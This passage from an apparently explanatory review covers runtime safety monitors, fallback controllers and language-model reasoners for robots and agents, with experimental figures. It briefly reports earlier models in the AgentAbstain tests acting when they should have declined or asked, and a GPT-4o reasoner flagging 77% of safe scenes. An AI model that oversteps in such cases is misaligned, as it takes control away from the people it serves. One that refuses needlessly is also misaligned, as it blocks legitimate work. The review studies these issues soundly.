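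More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. In most of the other cases, the position estimate was bad enough to justify an alarm by the paper's definition, but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. The test also treated stopping as harmless, because its only safety rule for the aircraft's position was to stay on the runway. At a real airport, another aircraft might be coming in to land. The simulated aircraft also couldn't resume its trip after stopping, because the method has no way to return to normal operation.

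### When the backup's model is wrong

A backup controller works only if its own model of the world still holds when it takes over. Fog or an unusual paint scheme may confuse a neural network, but neither affects a controller that doesn't use images, so a backup without learned perception is protected against much covariate shift. It has no such protection against concept shift. For example, worn motors respond weakly to any controller.

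In the braking example, suppose ice on the propellers cuts the drone's deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. It now needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but the switching logic still lets it get within 10.5 metres of the wall before it brakes. The drone hits the wall at 4 metres per second, even though the simple controller worked as designed.

The designers could have assumed a deceleration of 4 from the start, but the drone would then have braked earlier on every flight, and they would still have had to guess how bad conditions might get. Some later versions of Simplex add a monitor for changes in the physical system and a backup that tolerates certain faults, so they cover a wider but still limited range of conditions. Fallback-Safe MPC assumes that the wind stays within known limits and that the trusted sensors are accurate. Auto GCAS needs an aircraft that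 can still pull 5 g. A backup may also share the fault that caused the alarm, for example when both controllers read the same broken sensor.

### Steering back to familiar states

Many tasks have no verified backup controller. Nobody can write down the recoverable region for a robot that folds towels or pulls blocks out of a tower. But its designers do have data, and several methods use it to keep the robot in states where its policy and models are likely to work.

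Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced an early related method, Recovery RL, in 2020 for robots that learn by trial and error. It trains one policy to do the task and another to get out of danger. The second takes over when the estimated risk of a future safety violation becomes too high. The robot learns to estimate this risk from examples of violations, so it must first commit some, in reality or in simulation.

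Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, found a way to learn a filter from safe demonstrations alone. They adapted a tool from control theory, the control barrier function, which gives each state a value *B* that is positive in a safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

rate of change of *B* + γ(*B*) ≥ 0,

where γ is an increasing function that is zero when *B* is zero. For example, let *B* be a drone's distance from a wall in metres, minus a safety gap of 2 metres, and let γ(*B*) be 0.5 × *B*. When *B* is 8, the drone may approach the wall at up to 4 metres per second. When *B* is 2, the limit is 1 metre per second, and when *B* is zero the drone may not get any closer. If the policy's action breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't.

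In Castañeda and colleagues' version, the safe set consists of states that resemble the demonstrations. A neural network receives the demonstrated states as camera images and learns to assign them positive values. It learns to assign negative values to states that would follow from actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take. Because the negative values mark unfamiliar states, not necessarily dangerous ones, an unusual but harmless action can count as unsafe.

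They tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a controller simply drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angle turns, and the car spent 81% of the time touching the walls. The filter lowered this to 1.6%. In the other, a robot crossed a room with an obstacle in the middle, and the filter reduced the time it spent in collision or out of bounds from 47% to 0.3%.

A simpler filter blocked any action that was improbable given the demonstrations. With it, the car was in contact with the walls at least 8.8% of the time, and the filter interfered about 2.7 times as much. Another filter blocked actions when several models disagreed about their effects, and it hardly helped. Both filters let the original action through when none of 200 random alternatives passed, which may have weakened them. Castañeda and colleagues offer no guarantee for their own filter, because training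 encourages the network to satisfy the barrier condition only at particular examples.

To keep a robot in familiar states, a filter has to predict where each action leads, and these predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar states. For example, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, on images of a simulated car that never entered a dangerous zone. The model then predicted that the car would jump to a safe place if it drove into the zone. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

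UNISafe trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree, excluding the randomness each one already accounts for. It treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, just like a collapsed tower. For each state, it then estimates how close to failure the worst future moment would be, even if the robot acted as safely as possible. If the proposed action would make either kind of failure unavoidable, a fallback policy chooses a different action. This lets the robot turn away before it reaches states where the predictions are unreliable.

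The researchers tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The world model had learned from 720 runs, including 90 failures. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, the tower still fell 82% of the time, compared with 8% for UNISafe. Because the test used only sequences that had failed, it doesn't measure how often UNISafe blocks good moves. However, a person operating the arm remotely could still make the careful movements the game requires.

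A simulated test gives a better idea of the downside. A robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It had two policies, one learned by trial and error and the other by imitation.

| Policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
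| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Ignores uncertainty | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the imitation policy, UNISafe prevented about two-thirds of the failures, but the share of runs that ended without a result rose by almost as much as the failure rate fell. In terms of Chow's rule, the filter mostly exchanged errors for abstentions, which is worthwhile if a falling block does much more harm than an unfinished task.

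The uncertainty penalty helps most when examples of failure are scarce. In a simulated driving task, the researchers combined 1,000 safe runs with varying numbers of random ones, some of which ended in a crash. With no random runs, the filter that ignored uncertainty distinguished safe states from unsafe ones no better than guessing, while UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 84%. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%.

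If even the fallback action leads to a highly uncertain prediction, the robot halts. In the Jenga task, the filter coped with a change in the target block's colour, but it halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data. A robot at the edge of its experience can return to familiar states, but one that starts far outside it has no reliable way to tell which actions lead back. The researchers added the halt because the filter may act at random or make matters worse in such cases.

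### Familiar states that aren't safe

Going back to familiar states helps only if the policy works there. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) point out that compounding errors can make imitation policies fail even within their training distribution. They tested whether disagreement among five separately trained versions of the policy could identify failures in 480 runs of a robot picking up a sweet. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. When the policy failed, the five versions tended to agree on a wrong action.

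TAIL-Safe learns from outcomes as well as familiarity. It gives every moment a safety score based on whether the object is in view, whether it looks as it did in the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A neural network then estimates *Q*, the lowest score the robot will get during the rest of the run if it takes the proposed action. If *Q* is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises *Q* fastest. If ten steps aren't enough, the robot stops.

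The network needs examples of failure, and Ahmed and Begum collected them without risking the robot. They made a virtual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes, and ran the policy in it roughly 500 times per task. They moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the robot's actions. About 40% of the runs failed.

On a real arm, with objects moved and turned by similar amounts, the reported success rates were 20–25% for the policy alone and 100% with TAIL-Safe, over 50 runs of each of two tasks. (A rate of 25% isn't possible in 50 runs, so the figures for the policy alone must be approximate.) Beyond 5 centimetres or 30 degrees, the estimates of *Q* become unreliable. So TAIL-Safe can make a weak policy dependable only within the range of disturbances that its designers have simulated. Even within that range, the virtual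 copy can be wrong, since it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

UNISafe's block-pulling test also suggests that training a safety filter on examples of failure helps. The trial-and-error policy failed 28% of the time with a filter that was trained only on successful runs and treated everything else as unfamiliar, and 20% of the time with UNISafe, which also learned from labelled failures.

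Sometimes the safest available state is unfamiliar. Suppose a car's training data contains only driving within a lane, and a lorry comes towards it on the wrong side of the road. The grass verge is empty, but the car has never driven on grass. A filter that keeps the car in familiar states will hold it in its lane. UNISafe's rule would class both the certain crash and the uncertain swerve as failures, so it would be little help in choosing between them. A Simplex backup could steer onto the verge if its designers had proved that it can stop the car there, because its recoverable region depends on what the controller can do rather than where the car has been.

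### Turning back in time

An alarm is useful only if the system can still recover when it sounds. Fallback-Safe MPC ensures this by always keeping the fallback reachable, and Auto GCAS does so by basing its alarm on the predicted path. Robots that handle objects usually have neither safeguard, so how much can they recover after something has started to go wrong?

In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tried one of the simplest possible methods, retracing the arm's movements and letting the same policy try again. Like Ross and Bagnell, they start from the fact that a policy's own mistakes take it into states its training data barely covers. Putting a displaced object back is itself a difficult task, but the arm can always try to retrace its path.

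A small classifier similar to SAFE estimates the probability that the run will fail. When this exceeds a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy, the controller reverses the arm's recent motion, typically for 50 steps or more. It reverses the movements the arm made rather than the ones the policy commanded, because an arm that had been pushing against a table would otherwise undo a movement that never happened.

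Landeg and Tambe tested three vision-language-action models on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks also called LIBERO-10. The models had the same time limit with and without backtracking.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

These are good results for a method that needs neither retraining of the policy nor demonstrations of recovery. However, the gain for π0.5 may be overstated. In the runs not used to choose the settings, it was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6, while the gains for the other two policies stayed about the same. On a second simulated benchmark, all twelve settings that Landeg and Tambe tried with SmolVLA raised its success rate, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. They didn't test the method on a physical robot.

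Missed alarms explain very few of the remaining failures. With backtracking, SmolVLA failed in about 790 of its 2,500 runs on the long tasks, and only 23 of those failures came without an alarm. The first alarm also came early, on average after 11–22% of the available time, depending on the policy and task set. So in nearly all the failed runs, the robot had backtracked at least once and still didn't finish the task. Retracing the arm's path doesn't put a fallen cup back on the table, and the reverse movement may knock over something else. The policy may also need a new approach to the task, which backtracking doesn't supply.

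Backtracking can spoil good runs too. Let *S* and *F* be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without it. If backtracking rescues a fraction *c* of the failures and ruins a fraction *b* of the successes, the success rate changes by

*cF* − *bS*.

The better a policy already is, the more selective its alarm has to be. On an easier set of tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, so *S* is 124 times as large as *F*. Ruining 1% of the successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. On the long tasks, a threshold of 0.90 with retreats of up to 150 steps lowered π0.5's success rate from 94.7% to 92.8%.

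How early an alarm must come depends on what the robot is doing. TAIL-Safe detects trouble about 0.4 seconds ahead on average, which is enough time to correct a gripper's path but far too little for a person to step in. An arm that has reached past an egg can go back and try again, but returning to a familiar position won't help once it has cracked the egg. The most direct way to test whether an alarm comes in time is to try the available responses from the state in which it sounds, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did with simulated arms.

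## Reason about the situation and choose a response

Suppose a delivery drone is about to land when its camera picks up smoke from the landing pad. It should land somewhere else. If the camera instead picks up a keyboard beside the pad, the drone should land as planned. A novelty monitor may raise the same alarm in both cases, and a drone with one fixed fallback will respond to both in the same way. No single fallback suits every surprise, so on this view the system should work out what is happening and then choose a response.

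General-purpose models make this feasible because their training data covers much that a robot's own training data lacks. A drone company may have no footage of burning roofs, but a language model trained on internet text has learned from many descriptions of them. However, large models are slow, and a drone keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

### A fast check and a slow answer

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast check, a slow reasoner and a planner. Its plans allow for the time the slow reasoner takes.

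The fast check begins with an object detector, which lists what the camera sees. A small language model turns this list and a description of the drone's task into an embedding, *e*. The engineers have already stored the embeddings *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on from ordinary flights. The novelty score is

score = −max cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they don't. A score of −1 therefore means that the drone has seen an equivalent scene before. To set the threshold, the engineers score each stored observation against all the others and take the 95th percentile. (Most of the experiments used the five closest matches instead of one.)

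The monitor detects novelty, so it also flags unfamiliar scenes that are harmless. A false alarm only sends a question to a larger model, which is less disruptive than triggering a landing. Comparing text descriptions instead of images avoids some false alarms. On simulated car routes missing from the stored data, a check on image embeddings flagged 57% of ordinary scenes, while a check on text embeddings flagged 19%.

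After an alarm, a large language model reads the description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It then either lets the drone continue or picks a fallback.

The planner extends Fallback-Safe MPC, which always keeps a fallback within reach. The designers set a limit, *K*, on how long the language model may take to respond. At every step, the planner computes a normal plan and several fallback plans. All of them must begin with the same action, and the fallback plans must stay identical for the length of *K* before they split towards different landing sites. The drone can therefore begin to fall back before its landing site is chosen. Until the language model's answer arrives, the planner keeps open every fallback that was available when the alarm went off, which usually makes the drone slow down.

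One simulated flight shows why the wait matters. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction, *K* was 1.5 seconds, and each plan covered 4 seconds. It had four places to land: two patches of grass, a rooftop and a car park.

- At 3.0 seconds, the fast check raised an alarm, and the language model began to work on its answer.
- At 4.5 seconds, the model chose the grass. By then a drone flying at full speed could have moved 2.25 metres in any one direction.
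- By about 7.1 seconds, AESOP's guarantee required the drone to be in the chosen area, and it landed there safely.

A drone that made no fallback plans until the model's answer arrived could no longer reach the grass and crashed. Another drone always had fallback plans but ignored the delay, and it also crashed. It flew on as normal while waiting for the answer, and by 4.5 seconds the fallbacks within its reach were the rooftop and the car park.

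Across 500 simulated flights, AESOP reached the area the language model chose every time, compared with 23% for the planner that ignored the delay and 15% for the one that made no fallback plans in advance. AESOP's 100% follows from its design, as long as the answer arrives in time and the drone moves as its model predicts, and doesn't measure whether the language model chose well. The comparison is also a little unfair to Fallback-Safe MPC, which would normally begin its fallback at the alarm. That would avoid the delay, but it would also abandon the flight when the alarm was triggered by something harmless, such as a keyboard.

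### How good is the slow answer?

Sinha and colleagues tested the reasoners on written scenes for an imaginary air taxi. Each scene contained an anomaly, and the model had to decide whether the aircraft should continue or fall back.

| Model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning in writing | 82% | 28% | 77% |
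| GPT-4, answering at once | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose an aircraft meets 500 anomalies, 100 of them dangerous. With the best reasoner, it misses 11 dangers and diverts needlessly 40 times. If it always falls back, it misses none but diverts needlessly 400 times. Reasoning is the better policy if missing a danger is less than about 33 times as bad as a needless diversion (360 ÷ 11). Missing a danger is probably much worse than that on an aircraft with passengers, so a reasoner with these error rates shouldn't be able to cancel a fallback there, though allowing it might be acceptable on a small drone over an empty field.

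GPT-4 was the best reasoner but also the slowest. When the team flew a real drone, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason in writing, longer than the drone's 10-second planning horizon, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. It took 3.1 seconds on average over 500 trial questions, and they set *K* to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of those times. The fast check took about a twentieth of a second.

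The real drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, the model chose a blue box nearby, and when both boxes were occupied, it sent the drone to a holding area. When the fast check flagged a keyboard on the ground, the drone slowed down, then landed after the model classified the keyboard as harmless. These few demonstrations do not establish error rates. Every answer in the tests arrived within *K*, but about one in twenty of the trial questions had taken longer, and Sinha and colleagues do not specify what a drone should do if time runs out.

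All the models in the table are several generations old, so today's error rates are probably lower. Accuracy and speed may still conflict, because a larger *K* makes the drone fly more cautiously even when nothing is wrong.

### Working out the dangers in advance

AESOP chooses from landing sites that engineers defined beforehand, but a car park that was empty then may have people in it by the time the drone needs it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, which runs its slow reasoning before the alarm.

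1. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that match a general description, such as "empty flat roofs". The software stores their coordinates. Each query takes about 6 seconds.
2. A reasoning model lists the kinds of danger the robot might meet, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". This takes between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model.
3. The software measures how close descriptions of known safe scenes come to each danger in an embedding space. It sets a threshold for each danger that nearly all the safe scenes pass.
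4. After an alarm, the software marks as unsafe any place whose description comes too close to a danger, and plans a path to a stored site around those places. If it finds no safe path, it tries another site.

The check in the last step takes about 0.01 seconds and the planning about 1.3 seconds. This is much faster than asking a large model, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 13 metres during the planning. FORTRESS looks for a path only after the alarm, so unlike AESOP, it does not ensure that a fallback will still be within reach.

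Comparing descriptions with general dangers lets the robot recognise combinations that nobody listed. On a building site, for example, a four-legged robot may have passed both people and ladders safely. A person standing on a ladder is a new combination, and its description is close to the danger "Worker Injury".

In tests of telling safe scenes from unsafe ones, the best versions of FORTRESS had a balanced accuracy of 97% on written scenes for boats, 90% on written scenes for cars and 90% on data from a real four-legged robot. The best results from asking a large model on the spot were 83%, 86% and 87%. But the best version of FORTRESS used a different embedding model in each test. Voyage AI's model scored 97% on boats but only 73% on the robot, while Qwen2 scored 72% and 90%. A designer who chose the embedding model that did best on boats would have had worse results on the robot than one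 who asked OpenAI's o3-mini.

FORTRESS can anticipate only dangers that resemble something on the list. Ganai and colleagues argue that most unsafe scenes fall under a limited number of general dangers. As they asked for longer lists, up to 50 entries, accuracy generally rose and then levelled off. People still have to write the descriptions of good landing places.

### Comparing predicted futures

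A robot arm can sometimes predict the result of each response before choosing one. In *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the arm can continue with its policy, move its camera for a better view and get a new action from the policy, or plan a new grasp at the object's current position.

For each option, a model adapted from a general video model predicts a compressed version of what the camera will see 64 control steps later. A second network uses this prediction to estimate how far the task will have progressed, and the robot takes the option with the highest estimate. All options are compared at the same moment because a long repair could otherwise look better just because it had more time. If carrying on ties for the highest estimate, the robot carries on. ForkCast therefore needs no monitor or alarm threshold. Wen and colleagues trained it by running every available option from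 the same starting state and recording what happened.

They tested it on five simulated tasks with π0.5, the policy that Landeg and Tambe also used. In some runs the object slipped 4 centimetres, and in others a thin pillar hid it from the camera. The table gives success rates over 30 runs each.

| Method | No disturbance | Object slips | View blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 53% | 10% | 17% |
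| Camera moves on a fixed schedule | 37% | 10% | 23% |
| New grasps on a fixed schedule | 70% | 33% | 10% |
| ForkCast | 77% | 33% | 27% |
| Always taking the option with the most actual progress | 83% | 37% | 27% |

The results from the two fixed schedules support the claim that no single fallback suits every surprise. New grasps helped a lot when the object slipped but lowered the success rate when the robot couldn't see the object. ForkCast matched or beat the better schedule in each condition. There were so few runs, however, that some of the gaps mean little. For example, 27% and 23% differ by one run.

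For the last row, the researchers ran every option from the same state and kept the one that made the most progress over the 64 steps. Across the two disturbances, this succeeded 19 times out of 60, compared with 18 for ForkCast. The robot therefore failed mostly because none of its three options was good enough, and choosing better among them would hardly help, at least if short-term progress is the criterion.

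A more direct test used 16 decisions in which the options led to different amounts of progress. ForkCast chose the best option in 12 of them, compared with 6 for a random choice. After further training on 360 real runs, it also helped a real two-armed robot in all four settings tried. Each decision took about 1.4 seconds of computing, not counting the time to generate the options or move the camera, and raising the real robot's camera took about 5 seconds. That delay is acceptable when nearby objects are still, but too long if a glass is rolling off the table.

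### When a language model's instructions run out

AESOP's reasoner is separate from the policy it supervises. A language model working as an agent often has to do both jobs, so its developer has to tell it how to behave in situations its instructions don't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such guidance.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. Anthropic says in it that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It says good judgement "can adapt to novel situations" but makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, but favours firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

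By that reasoning, a developer could let an agent decide how to answer an odd email, but should give it a firm rule about deleting backups. Anthropic also gives reasons for its guidance, because it thinks a model needs to understand them to exercise judgement in new situations. A model that knows why it should leave backups alone might recognise that an unlabelled folder is a backup.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the constitution saying that it will probably be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases". As a further safeguard, Anthropic considers it crucial that people can continue to oversee Claude models and stop them from acting if necessary.

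OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes at length a passage from the Spec that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that privately decides what a person really wants is "substituting its own judgment".

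Its solution is to use judgement to notice the problem, then leave the decision to the person. For example, if someone asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as their decision. According to Mowshowitz, the model should try to cover each likely meaning of an ambiguous request, check when the user might not endorse the request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. As a firm rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if a task looks like a test or simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

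Both companies combine judgement with caution, but Anthropic relies more on the model's own values and reserves firm rules for cases where poor judgement would have serious consequences. OpenAI relies more on the model's understanding of what people want, and on asking them. In an explanation of the Spec that predates the reorganisation, OpenAI says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The two documents may therefore give somewhat different guidance to an agent that finds evidence in a user's files of a serious problem nobody has asked it about, though the agent should leave people in control under both.

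These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. In the AgentAbstain tests, earlier models from both companies often acted when they should have declined or asked, so good written guidance is not enough.

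### Is the reasoner lost too?

The main objection to this approach is that a situation strange enough to make the policy fail may make the reasoner fail too. Defenders reply that the reasoner learned from different and much broader data, so it should make different mistakes.

How much this reasoning helps depends on how often the reasoner and the policy fail in the same situations. Suppose the policy fails in 20 of 100 unfamiliar situations and the reasoner misjudges 10 of the 100. Both will be wrong in about 2 situations if their mistakes are unrelated, but in 10 if the reasoner errs only where the policy does.

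The air-taxi test partly supports the defenders. GPT-4 judged 90% of the anomalies correctly even though they were unlike what the aircraft ordinarily encounters, and it judged every anomaly correctly in a similar test with a warehouse robot. But Llama 2, which also learned from a huge collection of text, did little better than guessing on the air-taxi scenes, so broad data helps only if the model is capable enough to use it.

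Those scenes were also easier than they sound, because a burning roof or a leaking bottle of bleach is new to the robot but familiar to the language model from books and news reports. Sinha and colleagues wrote the scenes in ordinary words, so the tests mostly cover situations that are unfamiliar only to the robot. The written tests didn't involve a real policy, so they can't show whether it would make mistakes in the same situations as the reasoner.

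A reasoner can also make mistakes because the robot's perception system describes the scene incorrectly. In a simulated driving test, the anomalies included a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The object detector, trained on real photographs, often described the simulator's actual stop signs as pictures of stop signs, which made them seem anomalous. The best text-based check was right 70% of the time with these descriptions and 94% of the time after the researchers corrected them. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, reached 90% by looking at the scenes directly. This test covered only anomaly detection, but AESOP's slow reasoner reads the same kind of description. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by giving the reasoner images of the scene, though images won't reveal a worn motor that looks the same as a good one.

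A reasoner facing a situation it can't judge well may be too cautious rather than too bold. In the FORTRESS tests, GPT-4o caught every unsafe driving scene but also flagged 77% of the safe ones. A robot that relied on GPT-4o would behave much like one that always falls back, except that it would wait for GPT-4o's answer first.

ForkCast provides some evidence that a reasoner can help policies other than the one it was trained on. Wen and colleagues trained it on runs of π0.5 and then used it unchanged with two other policies. Under the two disturbances, success rose from 0% to 22% with one policy and from 5% to 23% with the other. The disturbances were of the same two kinds, however, so this doesn't show that ForkCast can handle new kinds of disturbance.

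The reply about different data is weakest when a language model has to judge its own situation, because the judgement it needs for an unfamiliar request comes from the same network, and largely the same training, as the behaviour that might be going wrong. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, expects AI to bring more and more situations in which intuition is less trustworthy. Firm rules and questions to the user reduce reliance on the model's judgement, but the model still has to recognise when a rule applies or when it should ask.

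## Carry on unless intervening is worth its cost

The responses described so far all interrupt the policy, which can spoil a run that would have ended well. On the fifth view, a system should carry on after an alarm unless some available intervention would improve the outcome enough to outweigh its drawbacks. An alarm is a prediction of what will happen if the policy continues. Whether to intervene also depends on what the intervention would lead to, so intervening can be a mistake even when the prediction is accurate.

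Suppose two delivery drones each have an 80% chance of failing. The first has lost its way, and an operator could fly it home. The second is over a lake with an almost empty battery, and nobody can do anything for it. A perfect failure monitor would give both drones the same score, but only the first is worth the operator's time. Let *Q*(continue) be the expected value of carrying on and *Q*(intervene) the expected value of intervening, with all costs included. The system should intervene when

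*Q*(intervene) − *Q*(continue) > 0.

A failure score carries information about the second term only.

### Equal risks, opposite decisions

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing term matters. Language-model agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The researchers replayed each run to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among cases that a failure predictor scored above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed throughout the scale, so no threshold could separate them.

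A standard correction cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but it didn't improve the decisions based on that score, because it left the cases in the same order. Training the same predictor on the value of a handover instead of on failure did improve the decisions. Their average shortfall from the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

The advantage held on 300 new tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the helper. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. The gains were small on mathematics and question answering, where the only help available was having the same model check its own answer.

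### What each response could still achieve

To find out what an intervention would have achieved, researchers have to try it from the same state, which is practical only in simulation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this for robot arms, running two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, for 1,562 episodes, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps and later restarted from these states 128,340 times. After each restart, either the policy continued or the arm first carried out a fixed recovery script. In the script, the arm freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if it had been closing it, and pulls back before the policy resumes control.

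A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success in the remaining time was at least 50%. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes. Only 14 of those failures contained any state from which continuing met the 50% threshold. When the script was also available, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither continuing nor using the script met the threshold from any saved state.

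Whether a robot can recover therefore depends on both its state and the intervention. The script didn't always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures contained a recoverable state whether the robot used the script or just continued. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding random noise to its actions, using the script instead of continuing reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 of 51 at one noise level, and from 51 to 41 of 87 at a higher one.

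Changing the policy can matter even more than adding a script. *RoboRecover* returned four policies to states where their own runs had gone wrong, and they recovered 15–20% of the time. The best other policy for each group of states recovered 58–70% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the states came from the original policy's failures and the researchers picked the best alternative afterwards. Still, another policy can recover from many of the states where the original one fails.

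The chance to recover often disappears early. In the 14 failures that continuing could have fixed, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the robot later dropped an object, that state typically came 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm triggered by a visible accident would usually be too late. Judged by whether continuing could still succeed, every real monitor was late in more than half of the cases. But an alarm at a random moment would have been late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so lateness alone doesn't prove that a monitor is bad.

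### The break-even false-alarm rate

Suppose the only response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. If nobody ever intervenes, a failing robot keeps trying until its time runs out and then needs a reset anyway. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all costs in resets, counting the time for a typical successful run of 97 steps as a tenth of a reset. These are their figures for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with the monitor that raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress.

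| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail | *p* | 0.1372 |
| Share of failures that trigger an alarm | *d* | 0.879 |
| Length of a failed attempt | *T* | 220 steps |
| Average time of the alarm in a failed attempt | *t* | 133 steps |
| Usual length of the successful attempts that trigger a false alarm | *S* | 116 steps |
| Average time of a false alarm | *s* | 61.9 steps |
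| Cost of one step | *k* | 0.1 ÷ 97 resets |
| Cost of completing a task without ever intervening | *C* | 0.2972 resets |

An alarm in a failing attempt saves the time that the robot would have wasted, *k*(*T* − *t*). It doesn't save the reset, which has to happen either way. A false alarm costs one reset plus the cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the time that the interrupted attempt would still have taken. That makes 1 + *C* − *k*(*S* − *s*). (At break-even, both rules cost the same, so *C* can stand for the cost of a fresh start under either.)

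Savings occur in a share *pd* of attempts and false alarms in a share (1 − *p*)*f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. Setting the total savings equal to the total losses gives the break-even rate:

*f*\* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × *dk*(*T* − *t*) ÷ [1 + *C* − *k*(*S* − *s*)].

In 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail and the monitor catches 121 of them. Each catch saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total of 10.8 resets. A false alarm wastes 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.24 resets, so the savings offset 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1.01%.

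The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. These added 78 resets, 67 more than the monitor saved. That is a net increase of about 0.08 resets per completed task, which matches the researchers' direct count. With π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Better detection can't change this result much. With OpenVLA-OFT, even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 3%. It would save at most 220 steps per failure, worth 0.23 resets, while the loss from each false alarm would still exceed a whole reset. The result doesn't depend on how heavily time is weighted, either. The progress monitor still lost when the researchers counted the time for a typical successful run as half a reset instead of a tenth.

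### Good detectors, poor triggers

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested monitors based on jerkiness of movement, disagreement between sampled actions, and classifiers modelled on SAFE. In the two strong-policy conditions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, none of these was shown to cost less than never intervening either. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't establish a gain. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs.

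Across four sets of episodes, five standard measures of detection accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. On cost, however, the monitors did better than never intervening in none of 15 comparisons. The accuracy figures were partly an artefact of run length. Every failure in the study ended at the 220-step time limit, so counting the steps in a finished run separated failures from successes perfectly.

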